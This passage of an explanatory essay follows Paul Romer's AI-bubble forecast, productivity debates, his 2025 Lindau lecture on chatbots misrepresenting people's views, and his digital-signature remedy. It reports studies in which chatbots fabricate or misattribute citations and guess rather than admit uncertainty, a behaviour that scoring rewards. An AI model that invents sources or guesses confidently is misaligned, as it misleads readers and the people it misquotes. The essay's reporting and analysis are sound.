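The slowdown Romer expected did not come within his two-year timeframe or in the months after. Coding agents reached near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's agents finished a growing share of the company's research tasks unaided. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three over a sign error.

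### Share prices and spending

Stock prices are less clear evidence of whether Romer was right. An investor who sold technology shares because of his warning would have missed a large rise, even after the falls of autumn 2026. Bitcoin did much worse than technology shares over the same period.

| | 29 May 2024 | Early December 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 16,921 | 24,187 (4 December) | up 43% |
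| Bitcoin | about $67,600 | $43,303 (low on 5 December) | down 36% |

The Nasdaq set a record in October 2026, five months after Romer's deadline. On 5 November it fell 5.5% in a day, to about 12% below that record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The December figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). From there, the index would have to fall another 30% to return to where it was when Romer spoke. The Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, so it is only a rough measure of the boom.

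"Just more machines, more chips" has turned out to be very expensive, and spending has reached a scale that would be hard to reverse. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed that amount in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It also reports that Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in.

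The economists in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026) disagree about whether the AI boom is a bubble. Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden, calls it "probably a bubble". He and Ryan Cummings argued in October 2025 that AI companies were spending more than any plausible earnings could justify, and he now also worries about their borrowing. He says this diagnosis has become fairly widely accepted. But he expects AI to raise productivity significantly, and perhaps transform it, so his concern is who pays for the boom and who profits from it, whereas Romer had said that people were overestimating the technology itself.

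Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, changes his mind from day to day about whether AI is a bubble. He finds it hard to see what would protect profits, because customers can easily switch between AI companies and an older model is good enough for most purposes. But he also thinks a small chance of enormous success can justify a high price. If a company has a 2% chance of being worth $50 trillion, that chance is worth $1 trillion. Furman also remembers calling Tesla a bubble in April 2017. Its shares have since risen about 2,000%, and he thinks no later collapse could make that call correct. Romer's forecast faces the same problem.

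Krugman is "surprisingly uncertain" himself. In the internet boom, the companies that spent the most captured little of the gain, which makes today's share prices hard to understand. But he doesn't see the popular craze for investing that he remembers from the late 1990s.

Others are more definite. Pekingnology's *Justin Yifu Lin warns U.S. AI bubble will burst in 5 years* reports that Lin, who held Romer's World Bank post a few years before him, fears a shock comparable to 2008. In *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!* (October 2026), Graham and Janis talked with Baker about the industry's mounting debt and questionable returns.

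Romer's forecast did not come true in the time he gave, because investors were still pushing prices towards a record in May 2026. By December, economists were taking the idea of a bubble seriously but still arguing about whether there was one. Romer had expected people to be looking back on it by then.

### Productivity

Romer's claim that digital technology never brought a new era of faster productivity growth is mostly right about the past. US output per hour did grow by nearly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, and economists attribute much of the speedup to computers and the internet. But growth then fell back to about 1.5% a year.

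Growth picked up again to nearly 3% in 2024, when few firms used AI for much of their work. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* lists a New York Times headline that reads "U.S. Workers Are More Productive Than Ever. A.I. Isn’t the Key." Christopher Pissarides, a labour economist who shared the 2010 Nobel prize, takes a similar view in The Next Web's *AI won’t restore an era of rapid growth*. In July 2026 he saw little sign of a boost from AI so far, and he thought it would barely affect up to four in ten jobs.

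The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity appeared in the same month as Romer's interview. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize later that year, calculated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, and would cut the cost of each by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

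Philippe Aghion, a 2025 Nobel laureate, expects AI to add more than 1 percentage point a year to growth over the next decade, though he warns that a few dominant companies could blunt the gains, according to Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026). That is about fifteen times Acemoglu's rate, but it doesn't require extreme assumptions. If firms automated 20% of tasks and halved their cost, Acemoglu's own method would give 10% over the decade. Acemoglu based his cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, before coding agents, so his estimate now looks too low for current systems. Roubini is much more optimistic than Aghion. Ma reports that Roubini expects US potential growth to rise from 2–3% a year to 4% by 2030, and perhaps to 10% within 25 years, with help from robots and other new technologies.

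Charles Jones, the economist who challenged Romer's growth model in 1995, offers a way to reconcile impressive AI with disappointing statistics. His *AI and Economic Growth* starts from Romer's insight that ideas are nonrival. He and Christopher Tonetti have also stressed bottlenecks, or "weak links," which arise when a job needs many different tasks and the slowest ones limit the whole.

Suppose AI does 60% of the work in a research project instantly and people still do the other 40% at their old speed. The project takes 40% as long as before, so researchers finish at most 2.5 times as many projects. Chen and Stratton found something like this in software, where agents sped up coding and the work then piled up at review.

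The same arithmetic gives a tenfold gain when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold gain at 99%, so most of the benefit comes as the last human tasks are automated. This fits Romer's view that coming close to replacing people achieves little, but it also means that today's weak productivity figures are poor evidence about what would happen if AI replaced them completely.

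## The 2025 Lindau lecture on unreliable chatbots and signed documents

On 26 August 2025, Romer gave his first lecture in Lindau, a German island town that hosts regular meetings between Nobel laureates and young scientists. The lecture was called "Digital Authenticity and the Future of Truth". The organisers streamed it to the public, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Opening of the 8th Lindau Nobel Meeting in Economic Sciences* (2025).

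By then his main complaint about chatbots had changed. Lemm (2025), in *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Romer expected Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft to collect everyone's messages and mix them with other material. People asking about his work would then be told "here's what Romer thought about innovation", whether or not he had thought it. He called such systems "a disaster" and said, "We should have strangled them in the crib", though a year earlier he had been reluctant even to slow innovation.

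In 2023 Romer complained that Copilot did too little. A programmer can stop using a useless tool, which mostly ends the harm. But a scientist whose views a chatbot garbles may never have used the chatbot and may never find out. Better models address the 2023 complaint but don't necessarily fix this problem, because people are more likely to believe a wrong summary from a program that is usually right.

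Scientists need to know who said what so that they can find the original argument, check it and judge its author's record. Growth theory gives Romer another reason to care about attribution. At the meeting's closing panel, he said that an idea's value is proportional to the number of people who can use it, and that sharing it depends partly on whom people can trust (Lemm, 2025, *Rethinking Governance in the Modern Economy*). A garbled version of an idea is as nonrival as the original, so it spreads just as easily.

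Romer also said in the lecture that for most of his career he had endorsed letting firms drive innovation, and that he now thought this "a catastrophic mistake". In his 1990 model, monopoly profits pay inventors for their work. In Lindau he stressed that companies such as Google and Facebook had used those profits to take over other markets and influence politics. His change of mind helps explain why he favours a remedy that authors and readers can apply themselves.

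### Impostors before chatbots

Romer was worried about false messages before he extended that concern to chatbots. In 2023 someone opened an X account under a name almost identical to his and invited his followers to invest in a dubious cryptocurrency fund, according to a profile dated 26 July in Carroll Capital, the magazine of Boston College's management school (Boston College, 2024). By then Romer had left social media and was teaching a course called Digital Self-Defense with Python. He told the magazine that nobody can trust a message without knowing who vouches for it and whether that person has been reliable before. The profile doesn't mention chatbots, and the impostor was presumably a person.

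Stern Strategy Group makes the link to language models in its advertisement for Romer's talk on AI hype. The agency says the hype is based on "a very dubious achievement", the ability of LLMs to invent claims convincing enough that many people believe them. This is the agency's wording, so it is only a rough guide to what Romer thought. In Lindau he combined the two worries: a chatbot can produce convincing falsehoods about what a real person said.

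### How often chatbots get their sources wrong

The evidence from 2025 mostly supports him, although much of it concerns news rather than science. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC report a test by 22 news organisations in 18 countries. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, then assessed more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The sourcing was seriously wrong in 31%, for instance because the chatbot credited a claim to an outlet that had not made it, and 20% had major factual errors. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

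Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar ran a narrower test for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). They gave eight AI search tools exact excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The AI tools still got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity failed on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%.

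Invented sources have also appeared in scientific papers. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, said it had found about 100 fabricated citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. Those 51 are only about 1% of the accepted papers, but reviewers had passed every one.

Chatbots show signs of improvement. The BBC ran a similar test on its own journalism in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of answers. In the international study, about half a year later, the share for the BBC was 37%.

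In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues offer one explanation for the errors. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers. They argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" scores higher.

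OpenAI, where Kalai works, compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%. It gave slightly fewer correct answers (22% against 24%), so nearly all of the improvement came from declining to guess.

Companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures are better evidence that Romer described a real problem in 2025 than of how large that problem was at the end of 2026.

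### Secret and public keys

Romer's remedy is the digital signature, a code attached to a file that shows which key holder signed it and that it has not changed since. The author's software creates two related keys. The author signs with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In the lecture, Romer said that if the check succeeds, the reader is most of the way to knowing that he said it and that "nobody's changed a bit since he said it".

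RSA is one of the methods that his research group at Boston College plans to support, according to the Center for the Economics of Ideas' *Authenticity in the Digital Age*. A toy version needs only small numbers. Suppose Romer publishes 33 and 3 as his public key and keeps 7 secret. To sign the message 4, he raises it to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

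He sends the 4 and the 16 together. The reader raises the signature to the public power, 3, and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, so the check returns 4

This matches the message. If someone changes the message to 5 in transit, the check still returns 4, and the mismatch exposes the change. A message of 5 would need the signature 14, which Romer can calculate because he knows the 7.

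The secret number, 7, depends on the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Subtracting one from each and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20, and 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than 20. Anyone can factor 33, work out the 7 and forge Romer's signature. Real systems typically use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody is publicly known to be able to factor.

They also sign a digest of the file instead of the file. A digest is a short number that a program computes from the whole file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the digest unpredictably. This lets a short signature cover a long document. It also prevents a forgery that works in the toy version, where a forger could start with the signature 2, compute 2³ = 8, and claim that Romer had signed the message 8. With a digest, the forger would still have to find a file whose digest matched the computed number, which is practically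 impossible with full-size numbers.

None of this helps if the reader has the wrong public key. An impostor could create a pair of keys, publish the public one under Romer's name and sign anything. Romer therefore posted his public key on both his website's contact page and GitHub, so that an attacker would have to tamper with two sites. In *My PGP Key*, Ayer calls checking a key only against its owner's website the weakest option. Using two sites is safer, but less so if the same email account can reset both passwords. GitHub also belongs to Microsoft, one of the companies Romer had just accused of mangling people's messages.

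Digital signatures could have exposed the fake Romer account on X. In *Verify my Identity*, Graves describes putting a signature on each of several public accounts, with a short program that lets readers check that the accounts are genuine. An impostor who copies someone's name and photograph can't sign a new message with that person's key. Followers would still have had to know about the key and take the trouble to use it.

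### Signed, but not necessarily true

A signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it. It doesn't show that the contents are true, since Romer could sign a file that contains a mistake.

Signing documents also does little about the chatbot in Romer's example. When someone asks what he thinks about innovation, the chatbot writes a new paragraph. Romer never signed that paragraph, so there is no signature to check, and a reader who is satisfied with the answer will never open the signed original. Even an accurate quotation can't be verified on its own, because the signature covers the whole file. Signatures mainly help people who already have doubts and want to check the source. That is useful to scientists, who are supposed to check sources anyway, but it won't protect Romer's reputation among people who don't check.

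Yael Tauman Kalai, an MIT cryptographer who spoke in Lindau two days later, wanted a more ambitious safeguard. She told journalists that security researchers should treat AI as an adversary, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Lemm reports that she hoped for a certificate that would let a user's device "verify that this AI answer is correct", with something like a red X on answers that fail.

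Her own field has produced related certificates called succinct proofs, which let someone confirm the result of a huge computation without running it again. SciLogs' *Cryptography* quotes Tauman Kalai on how Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, uses them to show that transactions are valid. But a chatbot can carry out its computation correctly and still produce a false sentence, so a proof of the computation would not show that the sentence is true.

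Certificates of correctness work when a program can test the answer to a question. For example, factoring a huge number is hard, but multiplying the factors to check them is easy. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) describes systems that supply checkable evidence with each result. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a paragraph fairly represents Romer's views on innovation. For a direct quotation, though, Romer's signatures could provide the kind of certificate Tauman Kalai wants. A chatbot could give the passage and a link to the signed document, and the user's device could check the signature and look for the exact words. That would catch invented quotations, but not misleading paraphrases or quotations taken out of context.

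The mathematics behind signatures may need replacing as well. Tauman Kalai said that cryptographers had been working hard to replace methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break them. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use led US officials in early December 2026 to urge a faster switch, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

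### Code and unsigned files

Romer also told the economists in Lindau that code would become as important a language for them as mathematics. On the closing panel he said that 200 years ago people could be economists without knowing mathematics, but "you can't now". If economists start sending each other documents that contain code, opening one could run a harmful program. He wanted a "new equilibrium" in which people don't open a file unless someone they know has signed it.

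Hardly anyone signs ordinary documents now, and an economist would call this an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing course alone. A reader who refused unsigned documents would have little to read, and authors gain little by signing because few readers check. If everyone signed, readers could refuse the exceptions and miss almost nothing, but many people would have to change their habits at about the same time to get there. Even then, a signed file might not be safe, since a trusted colleague can unknowingly sign an infected one.

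Past experience with digital signatures is discouraging. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with the well-known program PGP, and only a third succeeded. Digital signatures have worked where software handles them in the background, as in secure web connections and banking.

Romer's center is trying to make signing easy. Its planned app, Anchor, would create keys, sign files and check signatures, while a simpler app, Cleat, would only check signatures. Both would look up authors' public keys in an online registry that had verified each author's identity. Readers would not have to compare websites, but they would have to trust the registry, which would itself become an intermediary. The center was working on such software when Carroll Capital profiled Romer in 2024, and *Cracking the Code* (Bole, 2026)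 describes the tools as still in development in June 2026.

Some of Romer's students objected on other grounds, and one said that whistleblowers need anonymity to protect themselves from attack. Romer answered that false accusations from nameless people were a growing problem, and that nobody would trust a person who insisted on meeting in a gorilla mask. But journals commonly use anonymous referees, and this works because an editor knows who they are and vouches for them. People can also sign under a pseudonym that earns a reputation over time. The student still had a point, because neither arrangement does much for a first-time whistleblower who trusts nobody.

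Romer now blogs rarely. By July 2026 the archive on his website listed two posts from 2025, *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and *I Suspect that Xi is Not Worried*, and none from 2026. In Bole's June 2026 article, he said, "Coding is becoming very powerful, and very dangerous, partly because of AI-generated tools." This differs greatly from his golden retriever comparison of 2023, although he didn't say that AI can now write good software. He concluded that people have to understand code and "run fast to stay ahead of it". By then, most of the developers in Newport's survey were already having agents write their code.
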